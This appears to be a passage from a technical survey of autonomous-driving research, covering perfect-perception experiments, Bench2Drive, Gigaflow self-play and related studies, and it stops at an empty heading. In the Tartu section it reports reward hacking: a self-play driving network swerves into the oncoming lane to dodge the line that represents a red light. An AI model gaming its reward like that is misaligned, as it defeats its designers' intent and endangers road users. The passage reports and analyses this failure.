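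## Experiments that replace one part of the system with a perfect one

Ng's procedure corrects one part of a driving system for one wrong decision at a time, but in a simulator researchers can correct a part for whole drives. The simulator holds the exact position, size and speed of every object, so researchers can give the planner this information in place of what the system would have inferred from cameras and lidar. Engineers call a planner that receives the true scene a privileged planner. If it drives much better than the same planner working from sensors, imperfect perception made the driving much worse. Researchers can also replace a planner's forecasts with the movements that other road users go on to make, to measure how much poor prediction worsens the driving.

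These tests have to be closed-loop, meaning the simulator carries out the planner's actions and the scene changes as a result. An open-loop test only compares a proposed path with what a human driver did, so it can completely miss the effect of replacing a part. According to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026), removing the perception input leaves the usual open-loop scores almost unchanged, because they depend mostly on the car's own state, such as its speed.

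The gain also depends on the rest of the system. If a car misses something important on 20 routes out of 100, and its planner independently mishandles half of all routes even when it knows the scene exactly, the car drives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of routes without a mistake. Perfect perception raises this to 50 per cent. With a planner that mishandles only 5 routes in 100, perfect perception raises it from 76 to 95 per cent. Perception was equally bad in both cars, but perfecting it helps the second car almost twice as much. A small gain from perfect perception can therefore mean either that perception was already good or that the planner is poor.

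### Learning by cheating

Privileged planners became popular as teachers. In *Learning by cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained a network in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. The network received an error-free overhead map, 64 metres on a side, that marked the road, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It learned by copying about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. They then used it to teach a second network that had only a forward-facing camera. Such a teacher can show the student what to do in any situation the student gets into, whereas a recording covers only the situations that came up while it was being made. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes this kind of teaching among the main approaches to end-to-end driving.

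Comparing the teacher with the student amounts to an early swap experiment. Chen and colleagues tested both in a town neither had driven in before, and counted a drive as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision. In dense traffic and familiar weather, the camera student succeeded on 51 per cent of drives and the teacher on 46 per cent, a difference within the spread between runs. Perfect perception made no measurable difference in these conditions because both networks handled dense traffic badly. The autopilot they had learned from succeeded on only 60 per cent of drives.

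On empty streets in unfamiliar weather (wet or rainy sunsets), the teacher succeeded on every drive and the student on 70 per cent. In regular traffic, the teacher succeeded on 93 per cent and the student on 62 per cent. Perception was clearly the weaker part under those conditions. In dense traffic and unfamiliar weather, the gap shrank to 45 against 39 per cent. The student's perception had presumably not improved, but the planning was now so poor that perception errors mattered less, as in the example above. Even with perfect information, the teacher's success rate in dense traffic fell from 80 per cent in the town where it had trained to 46 per cent in the new one.

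Chen and colleagues also tried a modular alternative, in which one network drew the overhead map from the camera image and a second learned to drive on that map. On a test without traffic where the camera student never failed, this version succeeded on 30 to 39 per cent of drives, and on 58 to 65 per cent after they added training data with deliberate disturbances. Slightly unfamiliar views led to wrong maps, and the second network then failed. The camera was the same in both systems, so the loss came from errors in the map and from making the second network rely on the map alone. This supports Wayve's third claim, that the fault can lie in the representation that joins the parts, although it does not separate that fault from perception error.

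### Bench2Drive-Plan

*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), from Fudan University and other Chinese universities, compares privileged planners with camera-based systems on the same roads. It is the most careful swap of perception inputs so far. The tests use Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes of about 150 metres each. It has five routes for each of 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a construction site blocking the lane. The main measure is the Driving Score, which is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction.

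The researchers chose two planners with similar designs. PLUTO normally works from true positions and a detailed map, and VAD works from cameras. Both turn road users and lanes into sets of learned features and compute a path from those, so the researchers could swap their front ends. PLUTO scored 61.37 with VAD's camera-derived features and 64.74 with the true scene. VAD scored 44.31 with its cameras and 48.76 with the true scene. In both cases, using the true scene closed less than a tenth of the gap between the camera-based score and 100.

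PLUTO on camera features and the ordinary VAD have nearly identical perception, but their scores are 17 points apart. To find out why, the researchers changed the first system step by step into the second. PLUTO uses reference lines, which are candidate lanes that help it form its paths. Removing them lowered the score only to 60.01, and adopting VAD's way of handling other road users' motion lowered it to 58.39. That left 14 points, so the researchers turned to smaller details of VAD:

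| Change to camera-based VAD | Driving Score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.31 |
| Predict positions directly instead of step-by-step displacements | 47.48 |
| The same, and give the path more weight in training | 51.42 |
| Direct positions, and ignore objects detected with under 50% confidence | 50.53 |
| All three | 56.38 |

Together, these changes gained 12 points, nearly three times VAD's gain from the true scene. Not all of them are planning changes in the narrow sense, since ignoring doubtful detections is a way of coping with imperfect perception, and the weight given to the path determines how much training prioritizes driving over detection. The three changes fit the view in *Perception in Plan* (2025) that extracting features from sensor data has become reliable and the core challenge is now the interface between perception and planning.

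How a planner receives perfect information also matters a good deal. Another privileged planner, Diffusion Planner, describes every lane by 20 points regardless of length. This worked on its original dataset, where only 5 per cent of lanes are longer than 100 metres. In Bench2Drive 22 per cent are, and on a 200-metre lane the points are about 10 metres apart, too sparse to show the road near the car. Cutting each lane down to the part around the car before placing the points raised the score from 37.80 to 58.78. The map was accurate both times, so the gain came entirely from the change in representation.

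The main weakness of the experiment is that both planners drive badly. PLUTO completed only 36 per cent of routes without a disqualifying infraction. On left turns at junctions without traffic lights, its average Driving Score was 30.6, even with the exact position of every car. Two camera-based systems on the same routes, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 85.07 and 86.77, well above all five privileged planners in the study. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already trained a small planner, *PlanT 2.0*, on true object positions, and it scored 92.4. PLUTO's weaknesses could hide much of the harm from poor perception, as happened with the student in dense traffic. The same swap on a planner as good as PlanT 2.0 would be a much stronger test.

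A smaller problem is that PLUTO plans eight seconds ahead and the camera version only three, so the input was not the only difference. The published scores also don't include the spread between training runs, while PlanT 2.0 varied by about 1.7 points on the same routes. A difference of three or four points is therefore hard to interpret, but a loss of 20 or 30 points for these two planners looks unlikely.

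### Failures that remain with a perfect scene

PlanT 2.0 is a planner that takes a list of objects as input, so Gerstenecker and colleagues could move the objects and see how its plan changed. The planner was trained to copy a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, it still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in the road, it did not react. It had apparently learned to respond to cones wherever they stood.

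In another test, the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees, as if it had begun to pull out around an obstacle, while traffic was coming the other way. The planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. PDM-Lite only pulls out when the road is clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road. The planner relied on the car's angle and ignored the oncoming cars, even though it had their exact positions.

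These mistakes come from how the planner learned, and more accurate perception would not prevent them. In one exception, the car repeatedly hit a fence on some rural roads while making room for oncoming vehicles, because the "perfect" list of objects given to the planner did not include fences.

Even with perfect perception, a planner can also fail by waiting. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) tested a small system in CARLA that reads the true scene from the simulator and asks a large language-and-vision model for help when it gets stuck. Over 36 test drives, the car spent 23 per cent of the time waiting for an escape plan. This was one prototype, and its model typically took about 11 seconds to answer.

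### Students that stay below their teachers

Results on longer routes give more support to the view that perception matters. Longest6 v2 is a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each 1.5 to 2 km long. PDM-Lite, which has full information, gets a Driving Score of 73 on it. PlanT 2.0 and TFv5 are learned planners with much the same teacher, PDM-Lite. PlanT 2.0, which is given true object positions, scores 74.7, while TFv5, which uses cameras and lidar, scores 22.51.

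*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) showed that part of this gap comes from how the student is taught. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the student's sensors cannot detect, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle. The recordings then show the car braking for no visible reason, so the student cannot learn the real cause. PDM-Lite also has the exact speed and acceleration of every car, so it can safely pass with very small margins, but a student that copies those margins with rougher estimates will sometimes hit something.

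They therefore limited the expert to what the student could observe. The new expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera's view. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, and brakes for visible hazards nearby instead of relying on calculating precisely whether paths will cross. In unprotected turns it treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are. When the same student was trained on the same amount of data from the new expert, its score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.51 to 34.05. On the short Bench2Drive routes the gain was only 1.4 points.

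The expert did almost as well as before. It still scored 73 on Longest6 v2, though it completed 93 per cent of the route distance instead of 100, and its Bench2Drive score fell from 97.0 to 96.8. It therefore did not need information about hidden road users to score well in this simulator. The student's 11.5-point gain is hard to assign to either side of the argument. The student's perception was no better than before, but it had learned to drive in a way that suited imperfect perception, much as a person leaves more room in fog.

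Two kinds of failure remained, both in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, where perception was easy. The student gets its route as a target point some way ahead. If the point was far off or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became unusable. If the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it and ignored the vehicles and obstacles around it. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small network component at the end of the planner that gave the target point too much influence. Removing it raised the score to 40.70, and giving the student three target points (previous, current and next) raised it to 42.13. Together with the change of expert, these changes nearly doubled the score without any improvement to the sensors.

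Better sensors helped as well. Nguyen and colleagues trained the new student, TFv6, on a larger dataset with different combinations of sensors. With cameras covering the full circle, it scored 43 on Longest6 v2. Adding either lidar or radar raised the score to 52, and adding both raised it to 54. The order among these three is uncertain because scores varied between training runs, by 7 points when only lidar was added and by 5 with both. But all three scored about ten points higher than cameras alone, which supports Waymo's case for several kinds of sensor. The best version combined lidar, radar and a 140-degree front camera with a larger image network, and scored 62.

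The best results for each type of system show how much the answer depends on the roads. The last column covers 20 routes of about 12 kilometres in a town the learned systems had not trained on, and uses a distance-adjusted Driving Score.

| System | Information | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 | Unseen town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | Cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 62 | 4.0 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 92.4 | 74.7 | 13.4 |
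| PDM-Lite | Full information, hand-written rules | 97.0 | 73 | 58.5 |

The difference between the first two rows shows roughly how much imperfect perception lowers the score, and the difference between the last two shows roughly how much lower a learned planner scores than good rules with the same kind of information. On short routes, the sensor-based student beats the planner with true positions. On the middle benchmark, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from perception. In the unseen town, true positions add about 9 points and better planning adds another 45.

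These comparisons are only approximate because the networks and training data differ between rows. PDM-Lite also has an advantage in the last column because it is a rule-based driver that can solve every scenario in this version of CARLA's benchmark, and its rules cover the same scenarios in a new town. Its 58.5 shows what is possible in that simulator with full information, but not that anyone could write such rules for real streets.

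Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap between student and expert to imitation. A network that imitates good driving is trained on few examples of recovering from a mistake, so small errors grow. Planners such as Gigaflow, which learn by trial and error among copies of themselves, don't depend on imitation in this way.

### Perfect prediction

*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) also tests perfect prediction, using nuPlan, a simulator built on recordings of real traffic. It compares planners on two benchmarks. Val14 has 1,118 mostly routine scenes, and interPlan has 80 harder ones, with parked vehicles to get round, jaywalkers and lane changes in dense traffic. Both give a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, progress, speed limits and comfort.

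The planners tested combine prediction and planning closely, as the circular dependence between the two seems to require. DTPP builds a tree of paths the car might take and forecasts how others would respond to each. GameFormer forecasts every road user's path, including the car's own, and revises each path over several rounds to account for the others. DIPP starts from a forecast and a first plan, then adjusts the plan by optimisation. Each planner ran separately with its own forecasts, with the true futures of the ten nearest road users, and with no forecasts.

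For a simulator in which other drivers react, the true future is not a fixed recording. Distelzweig and colleagues generated it with the same simple rule that the simulator uses for other cars, so that it matched how those cars would respond to the plan. For pedestrians they used the recorded movements, since nuPlan does not simulate pedestrians' reactions. The scores in reactive traffic were:

| Planner | Val14: own forecast | Val14: true futures | Val14: none | interPlan: own forecast | interPlan: true futures | interPlan: none |
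|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP | 68.23 | 64.04 | 54.81 | 37.27 | 25.12 | 21.72 |
| GameFormer | 34.98 | 34.82 | 26.71 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 80.95 | 81.15 | 51.14 | 21.26 | 19.00 | 13.19 |
| DIPP | 77.65 | 79.02 | 56.86 | 21.25 | 12.90 | 13.07 |

Replacing forecasts with true futures raised scores by at most 1.4 points, for DIPP on Val14. On the harder benchmark, every planner scored lower with true futures than with its own forecasts. Removing forecasts lowered scores by 8 to 30 points on Val14, so the planners do need some prediction of what others will do.

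A much simpler planner, PDM-Closed, gave a similar result. It follows the current lane and predicts that all other road users will keep their present speed. On Val14, with the traffic replaying its recorded movements, it scored 41.07 without forecasts, 92.84 with constant-speed forecasts and 93.80 with the true futures. The simple constant-speed forecasts therefore gave nearly all the benefit of perfect prediction.

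Distelzweig and colleagues favour the explanation that these planners do not use better forecasts properly, though another possibility is that prediction beyond this level isn't a bottleneck. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian while crossing an intersection when it was given the pedestrian's true path, but avoided the collision when it used its own inaccurate forecast. DTPP ranks possible paths with a cost function that it learned alongside its own predictor. Exact futures are probably unlike the forecasts it learned from, so it may rank paths badly when given them. A similar problem affects any experiment that swaps in a perfect input without retraining the planner on it. One sign that DTPP could use the information was that true futures reduced its collisions on interPlan, although its total score fell by 12 points.

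The simulated traffic is another reason for doubt. The other cars in nuPlan's reactive mode follow a rule for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. They have no hidden intentions to forecast, unlike the oncoming driver at the left turn. Forecasting constant speed works well partly because most of these cars drive at nearly constant speed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much it helps to predict real people in tight situations.

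Distelzweig and colleagues found a much larger gain by giving the planner better options. PDM-Closed uses a scoring function to choose among 15 candidate paths, which combine five target speeds with three sideways positions a metre apart. All 15 stay in the current lane, so none of them works when the route requires a lane change. The researchers added candidates along every lane leading to the destination, with smooth changes of speed. With 60 candidates, the interPlan score rose from about 42 to 63.66, while Val14 fell slightly, from 92.28 to 91.60. Sixty candidates of the old kind scored only 42.96 on interPlan, so adding more options of the same kind barely helped.

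Most learned planners supplied worse candidates than this simple one. Distelzweig and colleagues took 15 paths from each and picked the best with the same scoring function. On interPlan, GameFormer's paths scored 3.95 and Diffusion Planner's scored 25.76. The conclusion that generating good candidates matters more than forecasting fits the view that planning is the weak part, but the benchmark strongly favours good candidates. InterPlan's score includes lane changes towards the goal, and the function that picks the final path closely follows nuPlan's measure. A real car has no such function, so it must learn or estimate which path people would judge best.

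### Real images and simulated people

The scenes in nuPlan come from real roads, but its planners receive labelled objects, not images. *Bench2Drive-Plan* tested whether images contain anything useful that the labels leave out by giving its five privileged planners the front camera's picture in addition to the true scene. In CARLA, four of them did slightly worse, by up to 2.8 points, and the fifth gained half a point. The researchers then repeated the test on NAVSIM, which consists of recorded real scenes. A planner proposes four seconds of driving, and the other road users follow the recording whatever the planner does. PLUTO gained 1.61 points on a 100-point scale, Diffusion Planner gained 0.85 and the weakest planner gained 6.88, while the other two lost about one point and half a point.

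This modestly supports the idea that real images contain cues missing from a list of true positions. A real pedestrian's posture often helps predict what the pedestrian will do next, while a simulated pedestrian's posture may not. The largest gain is the least informative, because that planner received the scene in an awkward form and the image may only have compensated for that.

*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses cameras and lidar, generates 60 candidate paths and has a separate component, the selector, choose one. It scored 92.8 on NAVSIM, compared with 87.88 for PLUTO, which used the true scene and no camera. Nguyen and colleagues report a score of 94.5 for human drivers on the same test.

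Li and colleagues published four of its failures. In the first, the car hit a vehicle that came into view only partway through the planned path and that the perception network missed. In the second, it followed the car ahead too closely, and in the third, it drifted over the edge of the drivable area. In the fourth, most of the 60 candidates were safe but the selector picked an unsafe one. The researchers concluded that perception coverage and selector quality both limit the system, and considered the selector easier to improve. The selector is a small network that judges each moment without considering what the car chose just before.

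Their other measurements suggest that better selection mainly makes the car drive less timidly. With a single candidate, the system's safety scores were already almost the same as with all 60. The extra candidates mostly raised its score for progress along the route, from about 84 to 90. The four cases were hand-picked, and without a count of each type they cannot show which is more common. The first case is also partly a product of the test. NAVSIM executes one four-second plan without replanning, whereas a real car replans many times in that period and might have braked once the vehicle appeared. Before the vehicle appeared, better detection could not have helped, but a planner that allowed for hidden traffic could have.

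None of these experiments covers the rare perception failures that worry Waymo. A simulator reproduces only the sensor faults that someone has programmed into it, and the tests are short. The 220 Bench2Drive routes add up to about 33 kilometres, the Longest6 v2 routes to at most 72, and the 20 long routes in the unseen town to about 250. A perception failure that occurred once every 10,000 kilometres would probably not appear in any of them, but it would be far too frequent for a driverless car.

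## Training drivers on scenes that are already described: self-play and scaling

Most of the planners in those experiments had learned by copying a rule-based expert or recordings of human drivers, and most drove badly even when given the true scene. This could be because deciding how to drive is hard or because copying is a poor way to learn it. Researchers can test which it is by giving a network a ready-made description of the scene, so that it has no perception to do, and letting it learn from practice. In self-play, the other road users in the simulation are copies of the same network, so they improve as it does.

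### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow is a simulator and training method that Apple published in February 2025. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driver that never received camera images or recordings of humans.

The simulated world consists of eight CARLA town maps with 136 km of road in total, which the researchers stretched, sheared and mirrored into 128 variants. Each run places up to 150 road users at random spots and gives each a destination, with up to three waypoints on the way. Merges, traffic jams and standoffs at junctions arise without scripting because many road users are heading to different places.

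Every 0.3 seconds, each road user receives numbers giving its own speed, steering angle, size and position in the lane, points along nearby lanes with the remaining distance to its goal, the road edges, and the stop lines and traffic lights. The numbers also give the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users, but not their acceleration, destination or driving style. At the left turn, the network would receive the oncoming car's distance and speed, but nothing about whether its driver is in a hurry. From these numbers, the network picks one of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. No separate part of the network forecasts what others will do or searches through plans.

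The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. The reward has nine parts. A road user gains a point for reaching a waypoint or its destination, and a little for keeping moving along its lane. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable acceleration, poor lane-keeping, reversing and crossing a stop line on red, and a tiny amount for each moment on the move. The penalty for a collision is

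$$\alpha + 0.1\,v,$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3, different for each road user. At 5 metres per second, a driver with $\alpha = 0$ loses half a point in a crash, which is less than it gains at the next waypoint. A driver with $\alpha = 3$ loses 3.5 points.

Most of the other weights are random too, as are vehicle size and responsiveness. Each road user receives its own weights as an input but not the others', so their intentions are hidden from it. The same network therefore controls cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic, and it has to cope with all of them. Up to 5 per cent of road users are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. After training, a researcher can set the weights to get a cautious driver from the same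 network.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000. Only half of the network's six million parameters choose actions. The other half estimate future reward, which is needed for training.

Most of this driving was uneventful, so training on it faced the problem that Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. Gigaflow's solution resembles the one their theorem suggests. The training program estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected, and discards the action if the difference is below one per cent of the typical maximum. This filter removed about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubled the speed of training. In a smaller test, a network trained without the filter also levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA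 benchmark.

### How well it drove

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained network on three outside benchmarks without adapting it to any of them. On three sets of CARLA routes, including an older version of Longest6, its Driving Scores were 93, 99 and 92. The best hand-written expert, which also had full information, scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up. On nuPlan's Val14 scenes, the network scored 93.8 and the best earlier planner scored 92.2. On Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, the network collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, while the best earlier learned driver collided in 4.59 per cent.

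Unprotected left turns and merging three streams of traffic into one without lights, which people usually consider hard, became reliable only after 90 to 1,600 million km. In one diagnostic test with a scripted oncoming car, the trained network turned left if the other car yielded and waited if it did not. It also changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead.

The researchers then watched every collision in the two benchmarks based on real recordings. In nuPlan, there were 15 in 1,118 scenes. They judged nine unavoidable because of sensor noise or an impossible starting position, such as another road user appearing inside the car's outline. In four, a simulated pedestrian who could not react walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Of these, 55.6 per cent came from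 the behaviour of simulated cars, such as swerving straight into the tested car, and 41.7 per cent began with the car already touching something. They considered the remaining five avoidable and the network's fault. The researchers were judging their own system, but they also published videos of the collisions.

In a separate test, the network drove more than 3 million km on average between incidents, meaning a collision or leaving the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give for reference the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every other road user in the test was a copy of the same network, and the researchers had set all of them to drive cautiously, so the result shows that careful copies of one driver rarely hit each other. They also removed the noise in the vehicles' motion and the random traffic lights, added a 10 cm safety margin to vehicle sizes,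 and let the network decide 15 times a second.

### What this would imply

If the benchmark results carried over to real streets, decision-making would not be the hard part of self-driving, because a fairly small network trained for a few thousand dollars would drive almost faultlessly when given a list of what is on the road. The difficulty would then lie either in producing that list, which is perception, or in the gap between simulated road users and real people. The first possibility favours Waymo's emphasis on sensors. Under the second, prediction is still the difficulty, but the task is to make simulated road users realistic enough to train with.

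The benchmarks offer some support for this reading. Their scene descriptions come from software that labelled real sensor recordings, so they contain hidden objects, wrong traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. Gigaflow's driver coped with these without training on them.

The results are weaker evidence about driving among people, because the simulated cars in Waymax, as in nuPlan, only keep their distance and do not negotiate. The network caused five avoidable collisions in Waymax over 98 hours of eight-second scenes, or about one every 20 hours. That is too many to call driving solved, though the rate on ordinary roads could be much lower, since these scenes are short and busy and the simulated traffic behaves badly.

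The list may also leave things out. Gigaflow represents every static obstacle as a parked vehicle, and it has no equivalent of the police officer in Shashua's example who signals that the road is closed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such a driver to it.

### The Tartu replication

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, applied the same approach to the real streets of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy it. Using the open simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map with 436 km of lanes, they trained two kinds of network, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The Deep Sets network condenses all objects of one type into a single summary. The Transformer compares every object with every other, which is slower, so it completed 57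 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days, while the Deep Sets network completed 630.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes: Driving Score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA test routes: route completed (%) | 56 | 84 | 97 |
| LAV routes: Driving Score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| LAV routes: route completed (%) | 52 | 80 | 99 |
| Longest6: Driving Score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
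| Longest6: route completed (%) | 36 | 67 | 99 |
| Waymax: scenes with a collision (%) | 4.32 | 2.20 | 0.43 |

The experiment cannot separate the possible causes of the gap, which include less practice, smaller networks, a different reward, and a training map unlike CARLA's. The study by Sisask and colleagues is therefore more useful for understanding how such a driver fails than for testing whether Gigaflow's scores are reproducible.

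In CARLA, the Transformer scored low mainly because it left the planned route and broke traffic rules. It hit 15 vehicles and one pedestrian over all the routes, a rate broadly similar to Gigaflow's. It also ran many stop signs, and Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 such violations. In 62 per cent, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to. In 24 per cent, the car stopped to yield, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line, and because yield signs are far more common there, the researchers did not penalise crossing it. As a result, training did not teach the network to stop when nobody was coming.

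Sisask and colleagues also examined 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 84 per cent came from a mismatch between two definitions of a violation. CARLA counts one if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line. The rest were reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The training simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the car loses points for touching it. The network learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. Gigaflow modelled its lights in much the same way but had very few violations, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain why.

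In tests on the Tartu map, the Transformer often did not follow priority rules. In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road, timed to collide if neither slowed down. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car that should have yielded. Hiding the stop lines from the network changed the outcome in only one scenario. At crosswalks, the car stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 per cent of cases. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it usually drove behind them without stopping, and in 15 per cent of cases it passed in front.

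Most of these failures occurred because training gave the network little reason to respect priority, not because it lacked skill. It could judge gaps well enough to avoid nearly all collisions. Designers have to write the rules correctly into the reward, which can use only information in the scene description. Sisask and colleagues report that they have not yet found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line. They consider their assumption of perfect observation a more fundamental limitation, and they plan to train with hidden objects and detection errors.

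### Conventions that people don't share

The priority result illustrates a general weakness of self-play. When two cars meet at a junction, "main road first" and "side road first" both prevent collisions as long as everyone follows the same rule. Copies of one network can settle on either rule, because each copy only has to be compatible with the others. In chess, a strategy learned this way still works against a stranger because the players' interests are opposed, but drivers have to coordinate, and a network with its own conventions is a hazard to people who don't know them.

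In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), the proposed remedy is a small amount of human driving. The researchers gave the network a bare reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. First they trained a separate network, the anchor, to copy a short sample of human driving. Then they trained the driver by self-play while penalising it for departing from the anchor:

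$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is the anchor's probability for each possible action in a situation, $\pi$ is the driver's, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The driver can still learn to do better than the anchor, but among equally good strategies the penalty favours the one closer to human habits.

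The drivers were tested in 10,000 scenes in which the other road users repeated what real people had done. The driver trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving, this fell to 0.7 per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent with three hours of data and 0.8 per cent with 30 hours, so more data made little difference. A leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

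Crashes also became milder. The share of at-fault collisions with a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. Without the anchor, the driver rushed, finishing a scene in 3.8 seconds on average compared with 6.4 with the anchor, because reinforcement learning usually values a reward less the later it arrives. However, the 30-minute anchor raised the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

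In addition to the 30 minutes of human driving, the simulation used starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings of people, though these are easier to collect than demonstrations of driving. The other people in the test were recordings that could not react, so a driver that relied on being let in would collide with them even if a real person would have braked. On the 200 hardest scenes, the drivers with an anchor still caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

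The comparison also used a self-play driver that had only the bare reward, so it does not show that Gigaflow, with its nine reward terms, is equally unlike a human driver. On a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings themselves and up to 0.66 for models trained to imitate people. Cornelisse and colleagues object that tuning Gigaflow's nine terms by hand is laborious and brittle, and the cars in Tartu that drove round the red line are a good example of the problem.

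The results point to the gap between simulated and real people as part of the difficulty, but they also suggest that narrowing this gap may take little data. It is unknown whether half an hour of data is enough for drivers who react, get annoyed or take advantage of a cautious robot, because nobody in these tests could do any of those things.

### Harder scenes and camera images

Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software to carmakers, built a self-play system intended to cover what Gigaflow leaves out. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) point out that Gigaflow's world has no construction zones, crashed vehicles or jaywalkers, and that its maps are all variants of a few synthetic towns. TerraZero fills real maps with randomly generated traffic that includes these missing elements, and it uses no human driving data.

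TerraZero scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. That benchmark leaves little room for improvement. Replaying the human driver's recorded path scores only 82.05, probably because the simulated traffic behaves differently from the traffic that driver was reacting to. The harder interPlan scenes are more informative. TerraZero scored 70.87 on them, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner, the one to which Distelzweig and colleagues gave 60 candidate paths.

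Even with exact positions for everything, the driver fell about 29 points short of a perfect score. Wu and colleagues broke down the score on a larger set of 335 such scenes, where the driver scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 67.1 for progress along the route. The car rarely caused a collision but often failed to get through. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that TerraZero had also practised on the kinds of scene that interPlan contains. The result shows that self-play can teach a driver to handle rare situations that engineers thought to include, but not how the driver would handle those they didn't think of.

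Self-play has also begun to be used to train networks that drive from camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator that draws what each car's camera would record in a very simple world, with vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, lane lines as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Reinforcement learning directly from these images would take far too long with a large network. The researchers therefore followed Gigaflow in training a small teacher by self-play on exact descriptions of the scene, then had it teach a camera network, much as in *Learning by cheating*. Unlike in that paper, the student drives every vehicle in the scene, so the traffic around it changes as it improves. In a test with a smaller network, this method needed about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images to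 reach the same score. *TerraTransfer* (2026) also uses a teacher trained by self-play, in TerraZero, on road layouts alone.

To adapt the student to real cameras, Rowe and colleagues froze its planner and retrained only the part that processes images. They trained this part on pairs of pictures, one real and one a box drawing of the same scene, to produce the same internal features for both.

On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real scenes as realistic images, the best version scored 38.5 out of 100, and the same network trained on human driving scored 35.7. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time in a simpler version that scored 33.2. When they dropped the step that matched the features of real and drawn images but left the planning part unchanged, the score fell to 18.5. When they kept that step but had the student learn from fixed recordings of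 driving in the simulator instead of practising there itself, the score fell to 18.6. For this system, poor perception of real images and a poor way of learning to drive lowered the score by about the same amount.

The scores are far below the 90s that self-play drivers reach on nuPlan. The two scales are different, so the gap does not measure how much is lost by driving from cameras, and Rowe and colleagues did not test their teacher on HUGSIM with the true scene. On HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the network trained on human driving scored 32.5 and the self-play network scored 21.6. The network trained on human driving drove fast enough to escape the attackers, while the self-play network yielded and got stuck. The box world also contains no debris, weather or unusual obstacles, so a planner trained there has never practised handling them, even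 if its cameras later detect them.

### Waymo's scaling study

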